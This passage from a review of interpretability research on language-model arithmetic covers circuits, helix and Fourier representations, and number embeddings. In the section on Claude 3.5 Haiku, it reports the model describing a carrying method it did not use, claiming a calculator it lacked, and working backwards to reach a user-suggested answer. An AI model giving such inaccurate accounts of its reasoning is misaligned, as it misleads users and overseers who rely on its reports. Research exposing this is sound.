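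In other cases the lens agrees well with interventions. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines how GPT-2 completes a span of years with a later year. The researchers used the lens to see which years certain neurons promote, then measured the neurons' direct effects with path patching. The results differed only in magnitude. Both methods measure what a component adds directly to the answer scores, so they should agree on late neurons that write to the output. This agreement is weak evidence that the lens would also match interventions on a middle layer, whose output later layers still have to process.

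The layer at which the answer appears also depends on the threshold for counting it as present. Mamidanna and colleagues counted the answer when it was among the lens's top three predictions, and saw it emerge around layer 24 of Llama 3 8B. *Addition in Four Movements* requires it to be the top prediction, which partly explains why the answer most often emerges at layer 28 in that paper.

### Choices that change the findings

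The choice of the second prompt can determine which components a study finds. In the task with people's names, Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name and detected only one of the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they changed the first mention and the correct name instead, almost all of their methods found all three. In arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues changed the operands and the operator in separate experiments, while Nikankin and colleagues let both change at once. A head that carries only the operator would have no effect in an experiment that changes only the operands.

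Stolfo and colleagues kept problems that the model gets wrong. On such a problem, the correct result may start with a low probability, so its relative change can be large even though the model was going to give another number. Nikankin and colleagues and Yan avoided this by using only problems that the model solves, so their findings describe only successful calculations.

Worked examples in the prompt can add a step to the calculation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), Gemma 2 9B received 16 examples with false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and learned to answer 3 + 3 with 7. The researchers used the logit lens to compare the scores of 6 and 7 after these examples with their scores after correct ones. The scores began to diverge clearly after layer 25, and two heads in layer 39 contributed heavily to adding the extra 1. The model seems to do the normal addition first and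 then apply the new rule. Stolfo and colleagues placed two correct examples before each question, which would not add a step of this kind, but some of the late effects they measured could still depend on the examples. Nikankin and colleagues used no examples.

The size of the effect also depends on how a component is removed. When Khan and colleagues set the output of the layer 20 MLP to zero, accuracy on sums of three numbers fell by 26 percentage points. When they replaced the output with the kind of average Mamidanna and colleagues had introduced, accuracy fell by 19 points. Heimersheim and Nanda consider averages slightly better justified than zero, because zero has no special meaning as an activation, but they generally prefer to insert activations from another real prompt.

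They also recommend different prompts for finding a circuit and for confirming it. Small changes, such as replacing a single operand, help narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm a circuit, a researcher should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, patch all the components outside it, and check that the model still gives the right answer. For arithmetic, that means changing both operands and the operator. The faithfulness test of Nikankin and colleagues is close to this, but it replaces activations outside the circuit with averages instead of activations from another problem.

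## Heuristics, rotations or digits: what separates the accounts

The three accounts could all correctly describe the same neuron. If a neuron in GPT-J is active whenever a + b ends in 5, Nikankin and colleagues would call it a last-digit heuristic, Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the period-10 circle, and Baeumel and colleagues would assign it to the group for the units digit.

### One neuron, three descriptions

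The first two descriptions also refer to different points in the neuron's work. Kantamneni and Tegmark model its input, before the nonlinear function, while Nikankin and colleagues record its activation afterwards. Suppose the input for a sum $s$ is:

$$x(s) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{10}(s-5)\right) - 0.9$$

The neuron's input is 0.1 for sums ending in 5, about −0.09 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and lower still for all others. If the nonlinear function turns negative values into zero, the neuron is active only on sums ending in 5, even though its input is a smooth wave.

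Other types of neuron fit more than one account in the same way:

| The neuron responds to | Heuristics | Rotation | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums ending in 5 | A modulo or pattern rule | One point on the period-10 circle | Units digit 5 |
| Even sums | A modulo rule | One side of the period-2 circle | Five of the ten units digits |
| Sums from 150 to 159 | A range rule | A short arc of the period-100 circle, plus the line for size | Hundreds digit 1 and tens digit 5 |

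Both papers allow for this overlap. Nikankin and colleagues describe Fourier features as part of a more complex mechanism and write that some heuristics rely on them. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the helix with decimal digits, which they regard as a helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. They accept that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods a model uses.

### Where the predictions differ

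The accounts differ most over how the model gets from the operands to the result. If it adds by rotation, one operation covers every sum. If it uses separate rules, it could have learned one rule well and a neighbouring one badly. If it works digit by digit, it needs some way to pass a carry from one column to the next.

The problems 26 + 39 and 27 + 38 both have the answer 65, but the first requires 6 + 9 in the units and the second 7 + 8. A neuron that responds to the angle that represents the sum responds the same way to both, while one that stores the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5 responds only to the first. Removing the neuron that stores this fact should make the model worse at 26 + 39 and leave its answer to 27 + 38 almost unchanged.

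The removal tests by Nikankin and colleagues don't show whether a model uses heuristics or rotations. Removing the neurons for one heuristic mainly reduced accuracy on problems that fit it, but a model that uses rotations could show the same pattern if each neuron covers only part of a circle. The effect on other problems would be more informative. If the model uses rotations, removing the neurons around 5 should also reduce accuracy on sums ending in 4 or 6, because those digits lie next to 5 on the period-10 circle. Independent rules for each digit give no reason to expect this. Du and colleagues had more success changing a final 0 to 2 than to 4, which fits a circle better, though they didn't design the experiment to test this.

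Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B are all less accurate when the operands are large. Rotation on the circles alone doesn't explain this, since it makes 92 + 93 no harder than 12 + 13. The drop in accuracy is still weak evidence against rotation, because the model also has to estimate the size of the sum and turn the result into a token, and either step could get harder for larger numbers.

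### The same boundary in GPT-J

The closest agreement between two studies concerns the order of the steps in GPT-J. The boundary that Kantamneni and Tegmark drew between building the sum (MLPs 14 to 18) and reading it out (MLPs 19 to 27) matches the one that Stolfo and colleagues had found between prompts with the same result (layers 14 to 18) and with different results (layers 19 and 20). The two experiments differed in several ways:

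| | Stolfo and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Four operators, numbers up to 300 | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Text before the problem | Two solved examples | Instructions |
| Problems the model gets wrong | Included | Excluded from patching |
| Evidence for the boundary | Indirect effects with equal and unequal results | Fit of the helix, direct share, neuron inputs |

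The boundary is therefore unlikely to come from one formula or one way of writing the prompt. The agreement supports the view that the MLPs before layer 19 mainly work on the operands and later ones mainly use the result.

Finding the operands represented before the result doesn't support rotation in particular, because the other accounts allow the same order. In the heuristics account, rules about the operands could come before rules about the result. Nikankin and colleagues also found heuristic neurons in GPT-J, so a difference in models can't explain the dispute. The conditions were quite different, however. Nikankin and colleagues used larger operands and no instructions, and GPT-J solved far fewer additions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a bare "a + b =" prompt worked much less well than one with instructions.

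The neuron formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted leaves the calculation open too. In layers 14 to 18, most of a neuron's input came from separate waves in $a$ and $b$. A simple input of this kind is:

$$x(a,b) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{10}(a-6)\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{10}(b-9)\right)$$

It reaches its maximum of 2 only when $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9, and its next highest value is 1.81. With a threshold between the two, the neuron stores a single entry in an addition table. A hundred such neurons could cover every pair of last digits without rotating anything, even though each reads its operands from circles.

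### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported what looks like an addition table in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using many units that are easier to interpret than neurons, then graphed how these units influence one another and the answer on a given prompt.

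For 36 + 59, the graph contains two paths. One uses approximate values of the operands and places the sum near 92. In the other, which uses only the last digits, a unit responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes results ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The first path can be imprecise, because the last digit identifies the right number whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. The model also doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes it. This may be one reason researchers have struggled to isolate carries in models that produce the answer as a single token.

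When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph does not show this procedure. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text and learned to calculate separately, so its description is poor evidence for the digit-by-digit account.

Other examples from the same work show that a model's written steps only sometimes match its calculation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it used the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, its written answer described using a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another version of that problem, the user suggested 4 as the final answer. The next step was to multiply an intermediate value by 5, so the model worked backwards from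 4 and gave that value as 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the written steps so that they led to the new one.

All the accounts can explain part of the 36 + 59 case. The approximate path resembles a range heuristic, but it could also use the line that represents size or a circle with a long period. The last-digit path fits both a modulo heuristic and a units group. The unit that responds to 6 and 9 is evidence for an addition table over a general rotation, because its response depends on which two digits produce the final 5.

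This evidence has two weaknesses. The units belong to the second network, and training that network to use few units at a time could split a continuous circle into what look like separate entries. The graphs are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say they can't rule out calculations their method misses, and the method doesn't explain why attention moves information from one position to another.

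### The same circles, another calculation

Small networks provide clearer evidence that placing numbers on circles doesn't determine how a network adds them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, such as 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Some networks placed the numbers on circles and added their angles, as in the Clock algorithm. Others also placed the numbers on circles but used a different method, called the Pizza algorithm.

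The Pizza algorithm starts by adding the two points themselves instead of their angles. For angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, this gives:

$$\cos\alpha + \cos\beta = 2\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$
$$\sin\alpha + \sin\beta = 2\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

Half of this sum is the midpoint between the two points. It lies on a line through the circle's centre, and the direction of that line depends only on $\alpha+\beta$. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180, so their midpoint is in the direction of 210 degrees. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30 degrees, in the opposite direction. Both midpoints lie on the same line because 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2 on the clock. Each of the 12 possible results has its own line, and together the lines divide the circle like a pizza.

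This first step suits a transformer because attention already adds vectors, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply sines and cosines. The MLP then has to identify which line the midpoint is on, whichever side of the centre it falls on. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite later work suggesting that MLPs do this by approximating an integral.

The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that the Clock algorithm lacks. The factor $\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}$ shrinks as the two numbers move towards opposite sides of the circle. For 4 + 10 on a 12-hour clock it is zero, so the midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines meet. With a modulus such as 59, a network can compensate by using several circles of different frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect copies of the algorithm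 in parallel. Networks also switched sharply between Clock and Pizza as their width and the strength of their attention changed.

A helix in GPT-J is therefore compatible with more than one way of adding. Tegmark co-authored both papers, and the GPT-J paper cites the Pizza algorithm as a reason for caution.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, questions how different the two algorithms are. It examines a Pizza network with modulus 59. In one group of neurons the main frequency was 15, so the neurons' responses repeated every 59/15, or about 3.93, numbers. A neuron that responded strongly to a number therefore also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. In both this network and the Clock network, each group of neurons narrowed the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the groups left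 a single number.

The researchers call this an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, for example, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 together determine its remainder after division by 12. At this level of description, Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm. The accounts of larger models also describe several incomplete clues that together leave one answer, but they disagree about how the model produces the clues.

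### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If arithmetic rules were tied to particular prompts, a model might need different neurons for "25 + 7 =", a word problem about cookies and a line of Python. Naganna and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each combination of operator and format, they collected 200 problems that the model solved. They used half to find the most important MLP neurons at the last token and the other half for testing.

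Of the more than 200,000 neurons in the second half of Llama 3 8B, 784 were important for addition in all three formats. Once each format's list of important neurons included 100 to 500 per layer, the researchers could keep only the shared neurons active in those layers and the correct answer retained nearly all of its score for addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons damaged the calculation quickly, while removing the same number of random ones had little effect. The layer where a probe could first decode the answer was also the same in every format, layer 19 in Llama 3 8B.

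The format still made a large difference to accuracy. For 2,520 multiplications with results up to 999, the models solved:

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

A missing multiplication rule can't explain most of the failures with symbols, since the same models solve many more of these problems in code. The models must have what they need to calculate the product but fail to use it properly on some prompts.

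Naganna and colleagues then tried to repair such failures. They took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. When each format's list contained about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from how strongly its neurons are active.

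The repair test does not support a conclusion that strong. The successful run had solved the same sum, so its late neurons may already have contained the answer. Inserting the answer would repair a failure whatever had caused it. The planned control, which takes activations from a different sum, would be more informative, but the discussion of the results compares the repairs only with random neurons.

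The study also checked whether shared neurons follow the same types of rule in every format. For addition in Llama 3 8B, 53.9% of them had exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, compared with 5.2% expected by chance. For the other operators, 20% to 25% did. This is a strict test, because one neuron can match several types and a small change in activation can push a match below the threshold. Even so, a rule that changes with the format may not fully describe what the neuron does.

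Mamidanna and colleagues found that the short transfer of operands that works for problems written in symbols fails almost completely on word problems and code. The two studies suggest that the form of a problem affects how the operands reach the last token more than it affects which neurons then process them. This counts against a separate set of rules for each format, but it doesn't favour rotation over heuristics, because either could operate once the operands have arrived.

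### Word problems with written-out reasoning

Most of these experiments require an immediate answer, but models often write out intermediate steps first. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) compares both ways of answering in the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 32 word problems from SVAMP. One prompt included an example with written reasoning, and the other included an example with only the answer. Both prompts led the model to write "The answer is" before its result.

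The researchers took the outputs of attention heads from the run with reasoning and inserted them into the run without it, just after "The answer is". Patching single heads had little effect, so they patched a selected group together. The distance between the two runs' predictions, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69, fell from 0.387 to 0.242. Activations from a different problem had a smaller effect, and random activations did not reproduce the effect.

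They then set the selected heads to zero. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model still solved.

| Heads set to zero | Equation only | Word problem, direct answer | Word problem, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Selected by patching | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Selected by their response to random activations | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Random heads | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The selected heads matter for bare equations as well as for written reasoning, so the two probably share some components. Without these heads, the model also left out the phrase that introduces its answer or copied numbers from the example, so the drop from 21 to 0 doesn't show that the heads add the numbers. Disabling heads chosen by their response to random activations did similar damage, and the sample is so small that each problem accounts for about 3 percentage points. Dura and colleagues studied which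 heads support written reasoning, and their results fit heuristics, rotation and digit-by-digit calculation equally well.

### Experiments that would decide between the accounts

A direct comparison would use one model and one set of sums, and count exact answers. GPT-J is a good candidate because researchers have already found both heuristics and a helix in it. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of its important neurons with fitted waves. Nikankin and colleagues removed heuristic neurons but did not replace their activations with idealised rules. Replacing them with rules that have as many adjustable values as the waves, and testing both on sums left out of the fit, would show which description preserves more of the calculation.

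Researchers could distinguish an addition table from rotation by removing the neurons most important for 6 + 9 in the layers that combine the operands, then testing 7 + 8. They could also set the circles of one operand halfway between 27 and 28. A model that rotates should then divide its probability between two neighbouring answers, whatever the other operand is. If the model uses a table of separate entries, the outcome should vary much more with the other operand.

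The Clock and Pizza algorithms should behave differently on pairs such as 33 + 32 and 35 + 30. Both sums are 65, so Clock should produce an equally clear signal for the last digit in each case. But 5 and 0 are on opposite sides of the period-10 circle, and Pizza gets no information from opposite points. If GPT-J uses Pizza, it should favor 65 over nearby numbers less strongly for the second pair.

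Researchers could use the tens digit to compare the digit and rotation accounts. On a circle for the tens digit, 150 to 159 share one point and 160 is 36 degrees further on, whereas on the period-100 circle each step from 150 to 160 is 3.6 degrees. They could fit both patterns to the states at the last token, insert the states each pattern predicts and count how often the model gives the intended answer. They would need to include sums with carries, which Baeumel and colleagues left out when they selected their groups of neurons.

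The most decisive experiment would be to train a language model from scratch on text and arithmetic that exclude every sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. A model that had learned a general rotation from the other sums should still solve 36 + 59, whereas one that relies on an addition table would have had no examples from which to learn the entry for 6 + 9.

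## Do number embeddings represent numbers?

To add, a model needs information about the numbers in the prompt, whether it uses heuristics, rotations or digits. For 226, all of that information enters through the number embedding, which the layers then turn into a number representation. Researchers sometimes describe findings about number embeddings as if they also applied to number representations, or vice versa.

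The answer also depends on what "represent" means. A set of embeddings could meet four different standards:

- Decoding: a probe can recover the value 226 from the embedding.
- Geometry: distances between embeddings reflect order and size, so that 226 is closer to 227 than to 300.
- Generalisation: the same pattern holds for numbers that the probe never saw in training.
- Use: the model relies on the pattern when it calculates.

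Decoding numbers from embeddings is, on its own, weak evidence that the embeddings represent them. GPT-J has a single token for each number from 0 to 361, and each embedding has 4,096 entries. A linear probe has one weight per entry, so it can fit any list of 362 values exactly if the embeddings are linearly independent, as random vectors almost always are. A probe could therefore score perfectly on its training numbers even if the embeddings were random, so researchers hold some numbers back for testing.

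### Early evidence from word vectors

In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed that a question-answering system scored 89 on questions that compare two quantities but only 49 on its test questions as a whole. The system had no explicit information about how large each number was, so they suspected that the information came from its word vectors. They trained probes to pick the largest of five similar numbers, decode a single number or add two numbers. Each probe was trained on 80% of the numbers in a range and tested on the remaining 20%. The table shows two of these tests for numbers from 0 to 999.

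| Source of the vectors | Largest of five correct | Typical decoding error |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 23% | 293 |
| word2vec | 78% | 19 |
| GloVe | 78% | 14 |
| BERT | 62% | 29 |
| Untrained character network | 87% | 10 |

Word2vec and GloVe are the closest parallels to the number embeddings of a language model. Both learn one fixed vector per word from the words that occur nearby, which was enough to encode the approximate size of a number.

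The last row shows that a probe can succeed on untrained vectors. The character network builds a vector for "226" from its three characters, using random weights. It did better than the trained word vectors because the digits already determine the value. This doesn't explain the results for word2vec, or for models that represent a number as one token, because their lookup tables contain no information about a number's spelling before training.

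Wallace and colleagues found that probes trained on word vectors worked within the range of numbers used in training but failed outside it. After training on lists of numbers from 0 to 150, the probes had to find the largest of five numbers between 151 and 160. They were right 14% of the time with word2vec and 19% with GloVe, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Value along a straight line

A common claim is that language models encode the value of a number linearly. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, based this claim on number representations, because LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B split numbers into digits and have no embedding for 226 as a whole. They trained a linear probe on the state $h$ at a number's last digit to predict the logarithm of its value:

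$$\log_2 x \approx w \cdot h + b$$

For numbers with 2 to 10 digits, the predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer. But even at the best layer, fewer than half came within 1% of the true value. More complex probes did no better.

The high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that could only count digits would seem almost perfect. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, digit count alone accounts for about 99% of the variation in the logarithm. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions mainly followed the length of the number, but they became much finer by layer 10. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number of the same length that was not in the prompt. These probes did worse, so the states contain more information than the length.

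Patching in Mistral 7B showed that the model doesn't use everything a probe can read. The base prompt asked for 5678 + 1234, and the source prompt had 9999 in place of 5678. At the third digit of the first number, a probe can read the number so far, which is 567 in the base prompt and 999 in the source prompt. Inserting the source state there at layer 8 changed the answer from 6,912 to 6,932, as though only the 7 had become a 9. The model used the digit but not the longer value. Probes could also read the number from the words that follow it, but patching those words changed almost nothing.

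A second intervention pushed the state at the last token along the probe's direction for the result. Applied to layers 14 to 19, it increased the model's answer in 73% of cases. Any increase counted as a success, and in one case the answer rose from 6,455 to 12,515. The direction influences the size of the answer, but the effect is too rough to show that the model reads an exact value from it.

### A probe built from waves

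In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) studied the number embeddings of models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have a single token for each number from 0 to 999. Each number therefore has only one embedding, which makes probing difficult. If the researchers hold out 42 for testing, an ordinary classifier has no example of 42 to learn from.

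They solved this by giving every candidate number $i$ a fixed code $s_i$, made of sines and cosines of $i$ with different periods. The probe then learns to match embeddings to codes:

$$\text{score}(i) = (W_{out}\,s_i) \cdot (W_{in}\,e)$$

The matrix $W_{in}$ compresses the embedding $e$ to 100 dimensions, and $W_{out}$ maps the code into the same space. The probe's answer is the candidate with the highest score. The codes for 41, 42 and 43 come from one formula, so the probe can identify 42 after training only on other numbers.

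Kadlčík and colleagues compared this sinusoidal probe with a linear probe for the value, a linear probe for its logarithm, and a probe of the same design with binary codes instead of waves. They repeated the test 20 times, each time holding back a different twentieth of the numbers. The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate and was nearly perfect in most models. In Llama 3 1B, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, so its success depends on how the embeddings are arranged, not just on the probe's flexibility.

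They think this contradicts the claim that models encode numbers linearly. But the two studies used different models and ranges of numbers, and one probed embeddings while the other probed later states. A linear probe for the value also fails this test if it reads 226 as 227. Number embeddings could contain a good linear estimate of size even if identifying the exact number requires the waves.

The largest OLMo model, OLMo 2 32B, is an exception. Its embeddings show little sign of waves, and the sinusoidal probe performs poorly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model can therefore do arithmetic accurately without a clear wave pattern in its embeddings.

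### What waves do to distances

A wave pattern can identify a number exactly without placing it near its neighbours. Suppose an embedding consists only of circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, all of the same size. The squared distance between the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ is then:

$$d^2 = \sum_{T} 2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi(a-b)}{T}\right)$$

For 27, this gives the following distances:

| Compared with 27 | 28 | 32 | 37 | 77 |
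|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2.40 | 2.85 | 0.62 | 2.00 |

The number 37 is the closest of the four because it has the same last digit, and even 77 is closer than 28. Real embeddings also contain a component for size, and their circles differ in strength, so the distances in a trained model will be different. But as long as the short periods are strong, distance reflects shared digits as well as closeness in value.

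Different models seem to arrange their number embeddings in much the same way. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured whether numbers with similar embeddings in one model also have similar embeddings in another. Every pair of the eight models agreed more on numbers than on a random sample of other tokens. The 63 strongest frequencies were also the same in all the models, although the researchers chose 63 because it was the highest count with perfect agreement. This agreement shows that the arrangement is not an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show that the arrangement follows numerical distance.

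### Peaks without separable remainders

Many papers detect waves by applying a Fourier transform to the embeddings and looking for peaks. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pre-trained model they examined, including transformers such as Llama 3, models with other architectures such as Mamba, and even GloVe. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

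To see what the peaks imply, they trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same text. They then used linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division by $T$ from its embedding, and adjusted the accuracy for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

$\kappa$ is 0% at chance and 100% for a perfect score. The transformer reached 96% for telling even numbers from odd and 85% for identifying the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, stayed at chance on both, although its peak at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

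A small invented example shows how this can happen. Two networks give the numbers from 0 to 7 these two-dimensional embeddings:

| Number | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (5, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 6) | (6, 0) |
| 5 | (2, 6) | (8, 0) |
| 6 | (0, 9) | (9, 0) |
| 7 | (2, 9) | (11, 0) |

In network A, the even numbers form one column and the odd numbers another, so a vertical line between the columns separates them. In network B, all the points lie in one row in which even and odd numbers alternate, so no straight line can classify more than five of the eight correctly. Yet at each period, a Fourier transform gives a wave of exactly the same strength for both networks. Both have a peak at period 2, where the wave is about 1.5 times as strong as at the neighbouring period of 2.67.

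The strength at period 2 is the same because it depends only on the average embedding of each group. If $\Phi_T$ is the total strength at period $T$ and its harmonics, $N$ the count of numbers, $\mu_r$ the average embedding of the numbers with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ the average of all embeddings, then:

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r}\lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2$$

In both networks, the even and odd averages are two units apart, and the formula gives 1. How well a linear probe performs also depends on how widely the members of each group spread along the direction that separates the averages. The variance in that direction is 0 in network A and 11.25 in network B, which is large enough to obscure the signal, the gap between the averages. In the LSTM, the ratio of signal to spread was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. Adding a transformer-like residual stream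 to the LSTM raised its $\kappa$ to 85% for even and odd numbers and 39% for the last digit.

The finding undermines conclusions drawn from peaks alone, but large language models also pass the stricter test. In eight pre-trained models, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, linear probes on the number embeddings scored at least 98% when predicting remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, the probes scored at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where they reached 84%.

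### What the pattern owes to written numerals

The peaks probably arise because people write round numbers, such as 20 and 150, more often than nearby numbers. Fu and colleagues tested this by replacing every number in the training text with a random one, while keeping each number's overall frequency the same. The transformer's embeddings still had the peaks, but numbers with different remainders were no longer separable.

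Separable remainders require information from the context. The table shows $\kappa$ for the last digit after several changes to the transformer's training.

| Training | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85% |
| At most eight numbers within view of one another | 77% |
| Only one number in view at a time | 45% |
| Text in pieces of two tokens | 41% |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 29% |
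| Numbers replaced at random | Chance |

The words around a number and the other numbers in the text therefore both contribute to the 85%, and no single source accounts for all of it.

The periods also depend on the base in which numbers are written. When the researchers trained models on six-digit additions in base 15, the embeddings had separable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 10, the separable remainders were modulo 2, 5 and 10. Since a number's last digit depends on the base, much of the structure in number embeddings describes decimal numerals, which is useful for calculation but isn't the same as representing the numbers' size.

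### From the embedding to the later representation

A model's answer must depend on the embedding, because the embedding is the model's only information about which number it has received. But the embeddings may only need to be distinct, whatever their arrangement. If they are linearly independent, a matrix can map them to any set of target vectors, so the first layers could in principle build circular representations of numbers from embeddings with no pattern.

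OLMo 2 32B may calculate with waves or in some other way. Štefánik and colleagues' study doesn't settle this because it excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters. They probed the layers of six smaller models with numbers from recipes, legal dates, medical classifications and mathematical problems, and found waves throughout. A new sinusoidal probe, which learns the frequency of each wave, was usually more than 90% accurate on numbers outside its training set.

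Accuracy was lowest in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked on most other middle layers, but not on the first or last. The middle layers concentrate the number in a few waves, while the embeddings spread it over many more dimensions. Because the two contain similar waves but arrange them differently, a result about one may not hold for the other.

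Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text. The texts included diagnostic codes, where a number is a label rather than a quantity. A stable pattern across these texts shows that the models identify numerals consistently, but not that they treat every numeral as a quantity.

The most direct causal test of the embeddings changed only four of them. Kadlčík and colleagues took the four numbers that their probe decoded incorrectly in Llama 3 1B and adjusted their embeddings until the probe decoded them correctly. The model's error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This suggests that the wave pattern helps the model, but changing four embeddings in one model can't establish that the model generally relies on the pattern.

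The model's other errors give mixed support. Of the four misread numbers, only the number 4 is among the operands of the addition test, which run from 1 to 499. It occurs in about 0.4% of the problems but in 4.6% of the errors. In the subtraction test, the misread numbers occur in about 0.6% of the problems and only 0.4% of the errors, so there is no sign that they cause more errors than other numbers.

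Training experiments provide further evidence. Pre-trained embeddings helped GPT-2 small learn to add, and Fu and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary text learned long additions faster than one trained on text with random numbers. But the second model had never seen numbers in a meaningful context, so its other layers, as well as its embeddings, may have been less prepared for arithmetic.

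The causal evidence is much stronger after the first layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark patched a helical representation of numbers in GPT-J, and Levy and Geva edited circular representations of digits in Llama 3 8B. Both interventions shifted the output as intended, though the digit edits usually missed the exact number.

Štefánik and colleagues intervened later still, on the result instead of the operands. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they moved its state towards a vector that their probe decoded as the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and 42% in division. They supplied the correct answer themselves and reported the best intervention strength for each layer, so the test shows that later layers can use a number in this form, but not how the models obtain their answers in a normal run.

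### Whether one representation serves several tasks

These tests all involve arithmetic, but models also compare numbers. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* examines sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. On average, the model assigned valid years 82 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

In the most important layers, attention heads copy the start year to the last token, and MLPs raise the scores of later years. Two of these MLPs favour exactly the years after the start year. A third mainly favours the next fifty or so, perhaps reflecting a limit on how long wars last. The researchers gave this circuit the real start year and the rest of the model a year ending in 01. This preserved 89.5% of the original difference in probability.

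GPT-2 small therefore uses the order of two-digit numbers, and the same circuit is active on related tasks. The researchers place this circuit between memorisation and generalisation. But a stored list of later years for each start year would produce a similar pattern, and the experiment doesn't test whether the MLPs read waves from the number's representation. Some properties of a number don't help with comparison, since knowing that 32 is even doesn't show whether 41 is larger.

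Addition and comparison may therefore use different parts of the model's representation of a number. The helix also works less well for multiplication and division than for addition, so no single pattern yet explains all the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B does use the same decimal circles for sums and for questions about months, but both require addition.

### Supplying the value directly

Even if ordinary embeddings lack a number's exact value, supplying it does not always help a network. Wallace and colleagues replaced each word vector with the number itself, on a logarithmic scale for large ranges. Their network picked the largest of five numbers correctly 99% of the time when the numbers went up to 99. Its accuracy fell to 68% when they went up to 9,999, compared with 71% using word2vec.

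More recent work on longer sums also points to problems beyond the embedding. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, tested models that had learned addition up to a certain length. Accuracy was nearly perfect within that range and collapsed beyond it. More favourable number representations and other remedies often extended the range, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it.

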